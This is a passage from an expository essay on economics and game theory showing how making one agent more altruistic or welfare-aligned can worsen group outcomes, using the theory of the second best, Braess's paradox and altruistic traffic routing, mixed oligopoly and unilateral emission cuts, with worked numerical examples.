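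Harberger's test applies directly to the response effect. For small changes, one can ignore agents that don't respond and agents whose actions are already at the best level for the group. Identifying those agents is manageable in a group of five but hard in an open market, where the agents that respond may be strangers.

### Cutting every fault, or the largest first

Other economists looked for reforms that are safe even when the parts interact. Lipsey's 2007 article goes through several of them.

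One rule is to reduce the largest distortion first. Lipsey tests it on a small country that makes good X and imports Y and Z, with a fixed tariff on Z. Because the tariffs make imports dear, people consume too much X. The best tariff on Y depends on which goods go together:

- If people use Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the tariff on Z, because it discourages the overuse of X.
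- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z.
- If people use Y together with Z, the best policy subsidises Y, because this encourages purchases of Z.

Cutting the larger tariff is therefore sure to help only when Y and X are substitutes. Tatsuo Hatta (1986) has a related result about lowering the highest tax and raising the lowest. As Lipsey reports it, this raises welfare if tax receipts go up in both markets, both goods are substitutes for the aggregate of all goods, and no other kind of distortion exists.

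The largest-first rule can fail among advisers too. Suppose three advisers have errors of +2, −1.5 and −1.5, so the average is about 0.33 too low. Reducing the largest error from +2 to +1.5 makes the average 0.5 too low. The rule fails here because the largest error is the only one offsetting the other two, which are both negative.

Another rule is that two small distortions are better than one large one. Lipsey rejects it, giving two tariffs of 50% against one of 100% as a counterexample. But by his own formula, welfare is about 3% higher with the two smaller tariffs. The single tariff is better only when each of the two smaller ones exceeds roughly 800% and the single one is twice as high. So the rule can fail in his model, but not for any tariff a government is likely to impose.

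A more robust approach is to shrink every distortion at once by the same proportion. Lipsey credits Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz with the result that this generally raises welfare when the distortions are taxes. This approach is the only rule on his list that doesn't depend on which goods are substitutes.

The constructed examples suggest that proportional reform works because it preserves any balance between faults, which correcting only one of them would destroy. If someone halves both advisers' errors, from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5, the errors still cancel. Whatever the errors are, halving all of them halves the group's error. The polluting monopolist starts with a markup of 0.5 and no tax. If a regulator caps the markup at 0.25 and sets a tax of 0.25, the price stays at 0.5 and welfare stays at its maximum.

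Lipsey objects that distortions come in many kinds, and that nobody knows how to measure an equal reduction in a monopoly, a missing market and a tax. Applying the rule requires little knowledge of how the distortions interact, but it requires a common measure of them and control over all of them. Someone who can change only one agent has neither the measure nor the control.

### The ideal rule as a best guess

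The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that ignorance can justify following the ideal rule. He called his approach a theory of the third best, for cases in which policymakers lack the information to find the second best. His argument starts with an economy in which every market follows its ideal rule. A fault in one market then shifts the best setting in another, in an unknown direction. If losses grow faster the further a setting is from the best one, the policymaker in that second market should keep following the ideal rule.

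Suppose the ideal setting is 0, but the best setting has moved to either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared distance from the best setting. Staying at 0 gives a loss of 1 either way. Moving to +0.5 gives a loss of either 0.25 or 2.25, for an average of 1.25. Moving to +1 gives an average loss of 2.

Lipsey (2012) accepts this reasoning but denies that any policymaker is in that position, because real markets already depart from their ideal rules. If you are at 2, and the best setting is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the same argument implies that you should stay at 2. In his view, Ng has therefore made a case for the status quo, whatever it is.

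Lipsey and Ng debated this again in 2017. In their joint *Concluding Comments to the Debate*, they agree that both theories are formally correct, but Lipsey still holds that Ng's main proposition applies only where the ideal rule is already in force.

Ng and Lipsey ultimately disagree about what a policymaker should believe. When the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting, the setting with the lowest expected loss is the average of all the possible best settings, weighted by their probabilities. Ng's policymaker puts that average at the ideal rule, and Lipsey's puts it at the status quo. Deciding which of them is right requires some idea of how the existing faults came about.

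Lipsey also objects that losses can't keep accelerating. Once a tax on peanuts is high enough that people stop buying them, raising it further does nothing. In his three-good model, however, losses stop accelerating only when the tax on Z reaches 86% to 135%, depending on the tax on Y. The objection therefore matters little for settings near the ideal rule, at least in that model. Lipsey leaves open whether it matters more in other models.

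Ng holds that a government should tax a factory for its smoke even if it knows nothing about how the tax will interact with distortions elsewhere. Lipsey replies that this isn't a case of ignorance, because everyone knows that smoke does harm and which way policy should move. The polluting monopolist is a counterexample to both. Its smoke does harm, but a tax equal to the damage lowers welfare because the monopoly already restricts output. So knowing that a fault is harmful in itself doesn't establish that correcting it will help.

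Ng's argument does apply to the two advisers. Suppose you know that the first is 1 too low, and the second is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If you correct neither, the group's error is equally likely to be 0 or 1, for an average squared error of 0.5. If you correct the first, the group is always off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Although the correction makes the group less accurate half the time, it halves the average squared error.

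That conclusion depends on how often the errors offset each other. If they offset with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p without the correction and 0.25 with it, so correcting the first adviser helps only when p is below 0.75. Errors with unrelated causes will offset about half the time, so the correction helps on average. But if a manager has tried many pairs of advisers and kept those whose average turned out right, most of the remaining pairs will have errors that cancel, and correcting one member will usually make the pair worse. So when a group has been adjusted based on its joint results, there is reason to expect that reforming one member will do harm.

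## Braess's paradox and altruistic traffic

Correcting one of the two advisers did harm even though the other never reacted. Drivers do react to one another, because when one leaves a road, traffic there speeds up and the road attracts others. Road traffic is therefore a good place to look for reversals among agents whose objective is exactly right.

### A free road that slows everyone down

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can lengthen every driver's trip. Futility Closet's *Braess’ Paradox* gives the usual illustration, in which 4,000 drivers go from Start to End through either A or B. The legs from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes when T drivers use them. The other two legs always take 45 minutes each. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

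Planners then open a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the leg from Start to A takes only 40 minutes, so everyone prefers it to the 45-minute leg to B. At A, everyone takes the shortcut for the same reason. Each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

Braess's paradox is related to the claim about alignment but isn't an instance of it, because the planners add an option and leave every driver's objective unchanged. In a constructed extension, making drivers in this network altruistic helps. A driver who stays on the road from A to End instead of taking the shortcut loses 5 minutes, but the 3,999 drivers on the leg from B to End each save a hundredth of a minute, or about 40 minutes in total. The selfish drivers keep taking the shortcut because it is still their quickest route. With 3,500 altruists,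 the average trip takes 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened.

### Drivers who count the delay they cause

Most of the theory models traffic as a continuous flow, in which a single car has a negligible effect, and examines what happens when some share of the traffic becomes altruistic. A road's latency, ℓ(x), is the time it takes to drive along it when the flow is x. An additional car spends ℓ(x) on the road and delays the cars already there by xℓ′(x) in total, so the road's marginal cost is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). A selfish driver chooses the route with the lowest total latency, while an altruistic driver chooses the route with the lowest total marginal cost.

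Altruists of this kind have an alignment weight of θ = 1, while a driver with a weight between 0 and 1 would count ℓ(x) + θxℓ′(x). Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that a driver's route has the lowest marginal cost exactly when the driver cannot lower everyone's total travel time by switching routes. If all the traffic is altruistic and latencies are convex (each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before), total travel time is as low as it can be, so altruism can increase it only in a mixed population.

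Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give a simple example of altruism causing harm. Two units of traffic travel between two points connected by three parallel links, with latencies of 1 + d, x^d and 1. Half of the traffic may use only the first two links, and the other half may use all three.

If everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take the second link, where the latency is 1, and the unrestricted drivers take the third. The total travel time is 2. If the restricted drivers become altruistic, they also count the delay they cause. A car on the second link spends 1 unit of time and causes a delay of d, so its marginal cost is 1 + d, the same as on the first link. The altruists may therefore move to the first link, and the unrestricted drivers may take their place on the second. The total travel time then rises to 2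 + d, because each altruist's trip takes d longer and nobody else's gets shorter.

The word "may" matters, because the altruists are indifferent between the two links and could equally well stay where they are. A constructed variant removes the tie by setting d = 1 and lowering the first link's latency from 2 to 1.9. Each case then has only one possible set of flows:

| | Flow on link 1 (latency 1.9) | Flow on link 2 (latency x) | Flow on link 3 (latency 1) | Total time |
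|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Restricted half altruistic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| All altruistic | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.9975 |

The loss comes entirely from how selfish drivers respond to the altruists. Each unit of traffic that altruists move off the second link directly reduces total latency by 2 − 1.9 = 0.1. But the second link is now slightly faster than the third, so selfish drivers switch to it until its latency is back to 1. Each unit that switches adds 2 − 1 = 1 to total latency, for a net increase of 0.9.

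An altruistic fleet can avoid this by committing all its cars to the second link. An unrestricted driver who joined them there would need more than 1 unit of time, so the unrestricted drivers stay on the third link and the total stays at 2. The fleet does no harm, as is true of any fully aligned agent that moves first. But it can't lower the total to 1.9975, because selfish drivers would fill any space it left on the second link.

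Without commitment, the fleet also provides a reversal in which only one agent changes. Suppose a single company routes all the restricted cars and minimises (1 − θ) times their combined travel time plus θ times everyone's. Selfish drivers keep the latency of the second link at 1. If the company already has y units there, an additional car adds 1 + y to the fleet's time and 2 to everyone's. The company is content when (1 − θ)(1 + y) + 2θ = 1.9, which leaves 0.1/(1 − θ) of its traffic on the slow first link. The total is therefore

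2 + 0.09/(1 − θ)

for θ up to 0.9, and 2.9 from there on. It is 2.09 when the company is selfish, 2.18 at θ = 0.5 and 2.45 at θ = 0.8. Every increase in alignment up to 0.9 makes the traffic worse.

It also matters who becomes altruistic first. If the restricted drivers do, the total jumps to 2.9 and stays above 2 until 99.7% of the unrestricted drivers have followed. If the unrestricted drivers go first, they stay on the third link and the total remains at 2, then falls to 1.9975 as the restricted drivers follow. The final total is the same in either order.

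### How bad it can get

The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest attainable total travel time. The perversity index is the total travel time with some altruists divided by the total travel time with everyone selfish. Both ratios are worst cases over a class of networks, so a perversity index above 1 means that altruism can increase total travel time on at least one network in the class.

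Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculates the index for series-parallel networks, which consist of links joined end to end or side by side. If latencies are polynomials of degree p and r is the selfish share of the traffic, the index is

1 + p × min(r, 1 − r).

It is highest when selfish and altruistic drivers are equally numerous, and falls to 1 as either group disappears. Brown's formulas give these values for the first four degrees:

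| Degree p | Perversity index at an even split | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Selfish shares at which the index is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33–67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 31–69% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.90 | 30–70% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.15 | 29–71% |

The proof uses two facts. First, a road's marginal cost is at most p + 1 times its latency, because differentiating a polynomial of degree p and multiplying by x scales each term by at most p. Second, in a series-parallel network, drivers who remain selfish spend no more time on the road after others become altruistic. Suppose there is one unit of traffic and every trip takes time t when all drivers are selfish, so the total travel time is also t.

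Total travel time is at most 1 + p(1 − r) times the original, a bound that is useful when altruists are few. The selfish drivers spend at most rt in total. By Brown's argument, an altruist still has a route that takes no longer than t, so the marginal cost of that route is at most (p + 1)t. The route the altruist chooses has a marginal cost no higher than that, and its latency can't exceed its marginal cost. Each altruist's trip therefore takes at most (p + 1)t, and the total is at most rt + (1 − r)(p + 1)t, which equals (1 + p(1 − r))t.

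A different bound is tighter when few drivers are selfish. Because latencies are convex, the total rises by no more than the sum of all shifts in traffic, each multiplied by the marginal cost of its route in the new equilibrium. The altruists' shifts can't increase this sum, since they have moved to the routes with the lowest marginal cost open to them. At most r of the traffic is selfish and has changed routes. Moving one unit of this traffic adds at most (p + 1)t − t = pt to the sum, so the total is at most 1 + pr times the original.

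Both bounds always hold, so the formula takes the smaller one. A three-link network like Hill and Brown's shows that no tighter bound is possible. With d = p and an even split, its total rises from 2 to 2 + p, a ratio of exactly 1 + p/2.

Brown's title compares two worst cases, which may come from different networks. It doesn't mean that a typical city with some altruistic drivers has worse traffic than one with none. Brown proves that for any mixture of selfish and altruistic drivers, sufficiently steep latencies make the worst case with altruists exceed the worst case without them. By Brown's formula, if 10% of drivers are selfish, the latency polynomials need a degree of about 8,000.

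The possible harm on real roads is smaller than the degree alone suggests. Traffic engineers commonly use a function from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which travel time is a fixed empty-road time plus a delay that grows with the fourth power of traffic. With the standard settings, a road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one, and its marginal cost is 1.52 times its latency. As long as no road carries more than its capacity, Brown's argument limits the harm at an even split to 26%, compared with the 200% that a degree of 4 allows.

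### When more altruists never hurt

Hill and Brown prove that in a series-parallel network, increasing the share of altruistic drivers never increases total travel time if every driver can use every route and every path through the network is a permitted route. They call a network that meets the second condition Braess-resistant.

Under these conditions, when a few more drivers become altruistic, traffic grows only on routes that altruists use and shrinks only on routes that selfish drivers use. Because the altruists were free to choose any route, an extra driver on a route that gains traffic adds no more to total travel time than one on a route that loses it, so total travel time can't rise.

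The three-link network violates the access condition because the altruists can't use the third link, which has the lowest marginal cost. If every car could use every link in the constructed variant with latencies of 1.9, x and 1, the total latency would stay at 2 when half the traffic is altruistic and fall to 1.75 when all of it is.

Altruism can make traffic worse even when all drivers have the same routes. Hill and Brown also describe a network of five links in which all drivers have the same four routes, but none may combine two particular links. When half the traffic becomes altruistic, total travel time rises from 4 to 5. The ban on combining those links makes the network behave like Braess's, where drivers can take the shortcut only from A to B.

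A constructed version with 4,000 drivers shows what the shortcut does. Take Braess's network, reduce the two 45-minute legs to 20 minutes, and add a direct road from Start to End that always takes 58 minutes. If everyone is selfish, 2,000 drivers go through A and 2,000 through B, and each trip takes 40 minutes. The shortcut makes no difference to them, because a driver who takes it also needs 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. It makes a great difference once some drivers are altruistic:

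| Altruists among the 4,000 drivers | Average trip, shortcut closed (minutes) | Average trip, shortcut open (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 39.95 | 44.5 |
| 2,000 | 39.95 | 49 |
| 3,000 | 39.95 | 44.45 |
| 4,000 | 39.95 | 39.95 |

An altruist who travels through A spends 40 minutes on the road and delays the other drivers by 20 minutes in total, for a combined 60 minutes. The direct road takes 58 minutes and delays nobody, so the altruist takes it. This leaves one fewer car on the leg from Start to A. If the shortcut is open, a selfish driver who used to go through B now goes through A and takes the shortcut, using both crowded legs. The leg from Start to A is then as slow as before. The altruist has lost 18 minutes without saving anyone else any time.

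With the shortcut closed, no driver can use both crowded legs, so the space that altruists leave stays free. A few hundred altruists are enough to reach the best possible average. With the shortcut open, the average doesn't fall below 40 minutes until 3,989 of the 4,000 drivers are altruistic. In this network, the shortcut does no harm when every driver is selfish, but it makes altruism lengthen trips by up to 9 minutes instead of shortening them slightly.

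The harm can also be very small. Yi and Wei study a modified Braess network that has a direct road and lets all drivers use every route. Total travel time rises until about 5% of the traffic is altruistic, but only by about 0.1%, calculated from their figures. At first, each altruist accepts a trip 4.41 time units longer, while the other drivers together save 4.38. In the constructed network the other drivers save nothing, so the loss is much larger.

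Yi and Wei turn this comparison into a general test for networks with linear latencies. Under some technical conditions, a small share of altruists does harm if the extra time an altruist accepts by switching routes exceeds the time the switch saves everyone else, after the selfish drivers have adjusted their own routes. The test requires only the all-selfish equilibrium and the latency functions, so a planner could apply it to a network before any altruistic vehicles arrive.

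Yi and Wei also identify networks where altruism helps or has no effect. If every trip passes through the same junctions in the same order, with a choice of parallel roads between them, altruists never increase total travel time. If all routes take equally long when empty, and congestion on every road grows with the same power of traffic, altruistic and selfish drivers rank the routes identically, so altruism changes nothing, however complicated the network is. More generally, under their assumptions, altruism can increase total travel time only if at least one route ends up with more selfish drivers than it had before.

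### Fleets that coordinate and fleets that move first

Yi and Wei show that letting one controller route all the altruistic vehicles together doesn't help by itself. If latencies are convex and the controller chooses its routes at the same time as the selfish drivers choose theirs, the equilibria are the same as when each altruistic vehicle decides for itself. Like a vehicle deciding alone, the controller mistakenly takes the selfish drivers' routes as given.

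It helps if the altruistic vehicles move first. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) studies a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are so close together that vehicles joining and leaving must cross paths. Vehicles passing through in the outer lane can stay among the merging traffic or change to the inner lane. The autonomous vehicles choose their lanes first, to minimise the total cost to all traffic, and selfish human drivers then respond. In this model, a larger share of autonomous vehicles never increases the total cost.

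Commitment protects against the harm, but adding more autonomous vehicles often doesn't reduce the total cost. Wang and colleagues find that the cost stays flat over whole ranges of the autonomous share and falls only at certain thresholds. A city that added autonomous vehicles gradually might therefore see no benefit for a long time, even if the vehicles worked as intended.

Whether a real fleet moves first depends on how its operator runs it. In the three-link network, the fleet has to keep its cars on the second link, even though moving a few of them to the first link would shorten total travel time on any given day. A fleet that recalculated its routes every morning from the previous day's traffic would move those cars. It would then adjust alongside the human drivers, like the learning agents discussed later, and could lose the protection of moving first.

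### When the number of drivers is small

With a limited number of drivers, each one has a noticeable effect on traffic, and even a fully altruistic group can get stuck. Chen and colleagues collect and extend results for such games when delays are linear and every driver has the same weight θ:

| | Selfish (θ = 0) | At weight θ | Fully altruistic (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination of roads: worst equilibrium | 2.5 | (5 + 4θ)/(2 + θ) | 3 |
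| Any combination of roads: best equilibrium, upper bound | 2 | 2/(1 + θ) | 1 |
| One road each, same choice for all: worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 4/(3 + θ) | 1 |

Each entry is the worst case over all such games, as a multiple of the lowest attainable cost. When drivers can use any combination of roads, altruism raises the cost of the worst equilibrium and lowers the bound on the cost of the best one, as in the cost-sharing games. This is again because altruists are less willing to switch, here since one driver's change of route can delay many others.

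When each driver picks a single road and all choose from the same set, altruism helps even in a mixed population. If a share s of the drivers is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, total travel time in the worst equilibrium is at most (4 − 2s)/(3 − s) times the minimum. This bound is 1.2 when half the drivers are altruists, down from 1.33 when none are. These results cover only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If drivers may choose roads at random, the ratio can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism.

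The figures 2.5 and 3 come from different games, so the rise doesn't by itself show that altruism made any particular game worse. However, altruism can worsen the outcome in the game that Chen and colleagues use to reach 3. Each of three drivers can take their own main road and side road, or a detour over the other two drivers' main roads and one of their side roads. Travel time is 2 units per user on a main road and 1 unit per user on a side road. If all three use their own roads, their total travel time is 9. If all three take detours, each main road has two users and the total is 27.

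When all three drivers are altruists, taking the detours is an equilibrium, because a driver who returned to their own roads would crowd the others there and leave the total at 27. A selfish driver would return anyway, because that cuts their own trip from 9 to 8. The total then falls to 21 when a second driver returns and to 9 when the third does. If even one driver is selfish, the only equilibrium without randomising has a total of 9, as checking all eight combinations of routes shows. Making the last selfish driver altruistic therefore raises the total in the worst equilibrium from 9 to 27, while the total in the best stays at 9. The altruists are indifferent about leaving the detours, but lowering the main roads' time from 2 to 1.9 per user removes the tie and keeps the pattern.

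Mixing altruists with selfish drivers can also remove every stable outcome. Hoefer and Skopalik (2018), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two identical roads, three selfish drivers and one altruist. Each road takes 4, 8, 9 or 11 units of time with one, two, three or four users. The total travel time is 32 with two drivers on each road and 31 with three on one road and one on the other, so the altruist moves to create the uneven split. A selfish driver on the crowded road then switches roads to cut their own time from 9 to 8, which restores the even split, and the altruist moves again.

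The instability does no damage here, since the total alternates between 32 and 31 and would stay at 32 if all four drivers were selfish. The example also depends on a third user adding much less delay than a second, which is odd. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that if delays are linear, then whatever the drivers' mix of altruism, a stable outcome always exists and drivers who switch routes one at a time will reach one.

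### Beyond traffic

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) look for the same effect in large populations whose members either cooperate or defect. They prove that altruists can lower welfare only if welfare is a convex function of the share who cooperate, so that it can dip in between but is highest when everyone cooperates or everyone defects. There must also be enough altruists to bring cooperation to the level where welfare dips.

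In their example, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 18u² − 17u + 20. Selfish members always defect, so an all-selfish population averages 20. The average is lowest, at about 16, when 47% cooperate. Hill and colleagues count this point as an equilibrium because altruists there are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. It is unstable because after a small shift in either direction, altruists would want to move further in that direction.

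Altruism can cause a more stable form of harm in the same game. If 70% of the population is altruistic and all the altruists cooperate, the average payoff is 16.9. Any altruist who defected alone would lower it further, but if all of them defected together, it would return to 20. Cooperation beats universal defection only when more than 94% of the population cooperates. The selfish members never change what they do, so the loss doesn't come from their response to the altruists. The loss is avoided if everyone is defecting when the altruists become altruistic, because they then keep defecting and the average stays at 20.

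## When others do more because one agent does less, and the reverse

In the three-link network, selfish drivers filled the space that altruists left on the fast road. Economists call actions like these strategic substitutes, meaning that when one agent does less, the others want to do more, and vice versa. With strategic complements, when one agent does more or less, the others want to do the same. Prices are often complements, because a shop that cuts its prices pushes its competitors to cut theirs.

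Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, base the distinction on marginal payoffs. Agent j's action is a substitute for agent 1's if an increase in a₁ reduces what agent j gains from doing a little more. If agent j alone adjusts, its best response shifts by

daⱼ/da₁ = −(∂²uⱼ/∂aⱼ∂a₁) / (∂²uⱼ/∂aⱼ²).

The denominator is negative at a maximum, so the slope has the same sign as ∂²uⱼ/∂aⱼ∂a₁, which is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. The response effect is this slope times ∂W/∂aⱼ, the value to the group of agent j doing slightly more.

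When everyone does too little of something useful, or too much of something harmful, complements work in an aligned agent's favour and substitutes work against it, because the others respond to its improvement by moving the wrong way. This is the usual situation, but in other situations complements can do harm. For example, if a power company expands output to benefit its customers, the smelters among them may respond by polluting more.

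### One welfare-maximising firm among rivals

A mixed oligopoly is a market with a few sellers, at least one of which pursues something other than profit. The standard example is a state-owned firm that maximises welfare. De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, asked whether such a firm does more good by maximising welfare or by maximising profit like its rivals. The example below uses the simplest numbers in their model, as Poyago-Theotoky (2024) sets it out in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*.

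Firm 0 is the one whose alignment can change, and it has n selfish rivals. All of them choose their outputs at the same time. If total output is Q, the price is p = 1 − Q. A firm that makes q units spends q²/2, so its marginal cost is q, and each unit costs more than the one before. Welfare is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what the firms spend on making them:

W = Q − Q²/2 − (q₀² + q₁² + … + qₙ²)/2.

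A selfish firm earns pq − q²/2. One more unit brings in p, reduces revenue from the firm's other units by q, and costs q to make, so the firm stops at q = p/2. A fully aligned firm ignores the fall in price, because buyers gain whatever sellers lose. It expands until its marginal cost equals the price, so q₀ = p.

If all the firms are selfish, each makes 1/(n + 3). If firm 0 is aligned, it makes 2/(n + 4) and each rival makes 1/(n + 4). Welfare is then

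- all selfish: (n + 1)(n + 4) / (2(n + 3)²)
- firm 0 aligned: (n² + 7n + 8) / (2(n + 4)²)

The last two columns of this table give the alignment weight for firm 0 that leads to the highest welfare, and the welfare it produces:

| Rivals (n) | W, all selfish | W, firm 0 aligned | Best θ for firm 0 | W at best θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | 0.3200 | 0.80 | 0.3214 |
| 2 | 0.3600 | 0.3611 | 0.67 | 0.3636 |
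| 3 | 0.3889 | 0.3878 | 0.57 | 0.3906 |
| 5 | 0.4219 | 0.4198 | 0.44 | 0.4224 |
| 10 | 0.4556 | 0.4541 | 0.29 | 0.4557 |

Full alignment gives a better collective outcome than selfishness when the agent has one or two rivals, but a worse one when it has three or more. De Fraja and Delbono conclude that when there are enough firms, one that wants to maximise welfare should act as if it wanted to maximise its own profit. They call this "rather paradoxical" in an earlier version of the paper, *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986).

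With three rivals, alignment raises firm 0's output from 0.167 to 0.286. Each rival cuts its output from 0.167 to 0.143, so together they cancel three-fifths of the increase. Total output still rises, which is good for buyers. But firm 0's last unit now costs 0.286 to make, while a rival could have made one more for about 0.143. The extra cost of shifting production to firm 0 outweighs the benefit of the higher total.

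More rivals make this worse. With n rivals, each produces (1 − q₀)/(n + 2), so an additional unit from firm 0 reduces their combined output by n/(n + 2) units, which is a third of a unit with one rival and five-sixths with ten. There is also less to gain, because a market with many sellers already produces close to the right amount.

The welfare loss in this model is small, at about 0.3% with three rivals and a peak of about 0.5% with five. The transfer from firms to buyers is much larger. With three rivals, buyers' gains from trade rise by 15% when firm 0 becomes aligned, while the firms' combined profits fall by 20%. The change would look like a success if judged by its effect on prices, even though total welfare falls.

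### The best weight is less than 1

De Fraja and Delbono compared a firm that cares only about welfare with one that cares only about profit. A firm with a weight in between produces q₀ = p/(2 − θ). An extra unit from it directly adds p − q₀ to welfare. It also displaces n/(n + 2) units from the rivals, each worth p/2 to the group, because a rival's marginal cost is half the price. Welfare peaks where the two are equal:

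p − q₀ = (n/(n + 2)) × p/2.

Welfare is highest at θ = 4/(n + 4), where n is the number of rivals. With three rivals, the best weight is 4/7 and welfare is 0.3906. Beyond that point, every increase in alignment lowers welfare, and from θ = 12/13 the group is worse off than if firm 0 were selfish. Even with a single rival, welfare falls from 0.3214 to 0.3200 as θ rises from 0.8 to 1, although comparing only θ = 0 and θ = 1 would miss this decline.

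A fully aligned firm can reach the same 0.3906 if it commits to its output before its rivals choose theirs. It then accounts for the rival output it will displace and makes 7/32 (about 0.219), more than a selfish firm would make but less than an aligned firm without commitment. A firm with θ = 4/7 chooses the same output when all firms move at once, so caring somewhat less about welfare is a substitute for commitment when a firm can't commit. Owners who reward managers for sales exploit their rivals' responses in a similar way, but for profit.

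Matsumura's *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly* (1998) applied this idea to state-owned firms. When a government sells some of its shares, the firm maximises a weighted average of welfare and its own profit, so the government's stake corresponds to θ. Matsumura finds that in a market of two firms, the government should sell some but not all of its shares. Poyago-Theotoky reports a later result by Lin and Matsumura that the best fraction to sell grows with the number of private firms, as the formula 4/(n + 4) also implies.

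The harm also depends on how many firms are already aligned. In a constructed extension, the four firms in the three-rival market become fully aligned one after another:

| Aligned firms out of four | Welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3889 |
| 1 | 0.3878 |
| 2 | 0.3906 |
| 3 | 0.3951 |
| 4 | 0.4000 |

Only the first step lowers welfare, and the last raises it to the highest level attainable. With eleven firms, the loss lasts longer. Welfare falls until three firms are aligned, and it doesn't exceed its starting level until eight are. If a programme aligned the firms one by one and checked welfare after each, its first seven checks would show no gain over the starting level.

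### When the loss grows and when it disappears

These results depend on rising costs. If every firm could make any number of units at the same constant cost, an aligned firm would expand until the price equalled that cost. Its rivals would shut down, but nothing would be lost, because no unit would cost more than the one it replaced.

The loss can be much larger if the aligned firm has higher production costs. Poyago-Theotoky describes a market in which a private firm produces at no cost and a public firm pays a constant c per unit. In a constructed calculation with c = 0.3 and the same price formula, a selfish firm 0 makes 0.133 units, its rival makes 0.433, and welfare is 0.366. If firm 0 becomes fully aligned, it makes 0.4 units, the rival makes only 0.3, and welfare falls to 0.335, a loss of 8.5%. Alignment lowers welfare in this market whenever c is between 1/8 and 1/2. At c = 0.3, an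 aligned firm that could commit to its output in advance would produce nothing, which would raise welfare to 0.375.

It is unclear whether real public firms are less efficient. Poyago-Theotoky describes the results of the many empirical studies as mixed. For other kinds of agents, the example suggests checking whether the agent being aligned is better or worse at the task than those it will displace.

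Entry and exit can turn the loss into a gain. Suppose each firm in the four-firm market also has a fixed cost of 1/24, which is just enough to leave selfish firms with no profit. Welfare net of fixed costs is 0.2222 when all four are selfish. When firm 0 becomes aligned, welfare at first drops to 0.2211, and the three rivals start losing money. If one of them leaves, the price returns to 1/3, the remaining two break even, and the saved fixed cost helps raise welfare to 0.2361. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Matsumura and Kanda proved in 2005 that pure welfare maximisation is the best policy when domestic firms can enter freely. Full alignment can therefore look like a mistake if welfare is measured before firms have had time to enter or leave.

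A regulator can also remove the problem by correcting the selfish firms' incentives. If it pays every firm in the four-firm market a subsidy of 0.2 per unit, each makes 0.2 units and welfare reaches 0.4, whether or not firm 0 is aligned. This is a case of the privatisation neutrality theorem.

The order of moves matters too. *Privatization in Oligopoly* (Capuano and De Feo, 2008) lets firms choose whether to move early or late, and includes the cost of raising taxes. In this model, privatisation raises welfare only if it makes the firm more efficient.

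### One country that cuts its emissions

Cross-border pollution has the same structure. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, while all countries benefit from the total. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) examined what happens when one country unselfishly cuts more than its own interest requires.

Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model. Country i gains B(Q) from total cuts Q and pays C(qᵢ) for its own. Each additional unit of cuts brings a smaller benefit than the last and costs more. The unselfish country also places a value h on every unit of total cuts. If the others together cut one unit more, country i changes its own cuts by

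B″/(C″ − B″),

which lies between −1 and 0. The others therefore offset some of an unselfish cut but never all of it, and total emissions fall by less than the unselfish country's own reduction. How much they offset depends on B″. If each tonne does the same damage whatever the total, B″ is 0 and nobody has a reason to respond.

Lower emissions don't guarantee higher welfare, however. In a constructed version with three countries, let each country's benefit be Q − Q²/2 and its cost q²/2:

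| | Each selfish country cuts | Aligned country cuts | Total cuts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | 1/4 | – | 3/4 | 1.3125 |
| One fully aligned | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.3056 |

The aligned country doubles its effort, the other two together reduce theirs by two-thirds of that increase, and emissions still fall. But the aligned country's last unit of cuts costs 1/2, while the others could each make another for about 1/6. This is the oligopoly result again, with a loss of about 0.5% that environmental campaigners would miss if they counted only emissions.

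Hoel also found that an unselfish country can raise total emissions if the countries go on to negotiate, because a country that will make deep cuts anyway has less to offer in return for cuts by others. Offsetting can't explain the rise, because the slope never reaches −1.

A constructed example with two countries shows how this differs from offsetting. Each unit of cuts is worth 1 to each country, whatever the total, and a country loses q²/2 by cutting q units. Without a treaty, a selfish country cuts 1 unit. A proposed treaty requires each country to cut 2. If both are selfish, each has a net benefit of 1.5 without the treaty and 2 with it, so both sign and they cut 4 units in total.

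If the first country is fully aligned, it will cut 2 units with or without the treaty. The second country gets 2.5 by refusing to sign and cutting only 1, so it refuses. Total cuts drop from 4 to 3, and welfare drops from 4 to 3.5, a loss of 12.5%, which is far more than in the case of offsetting.

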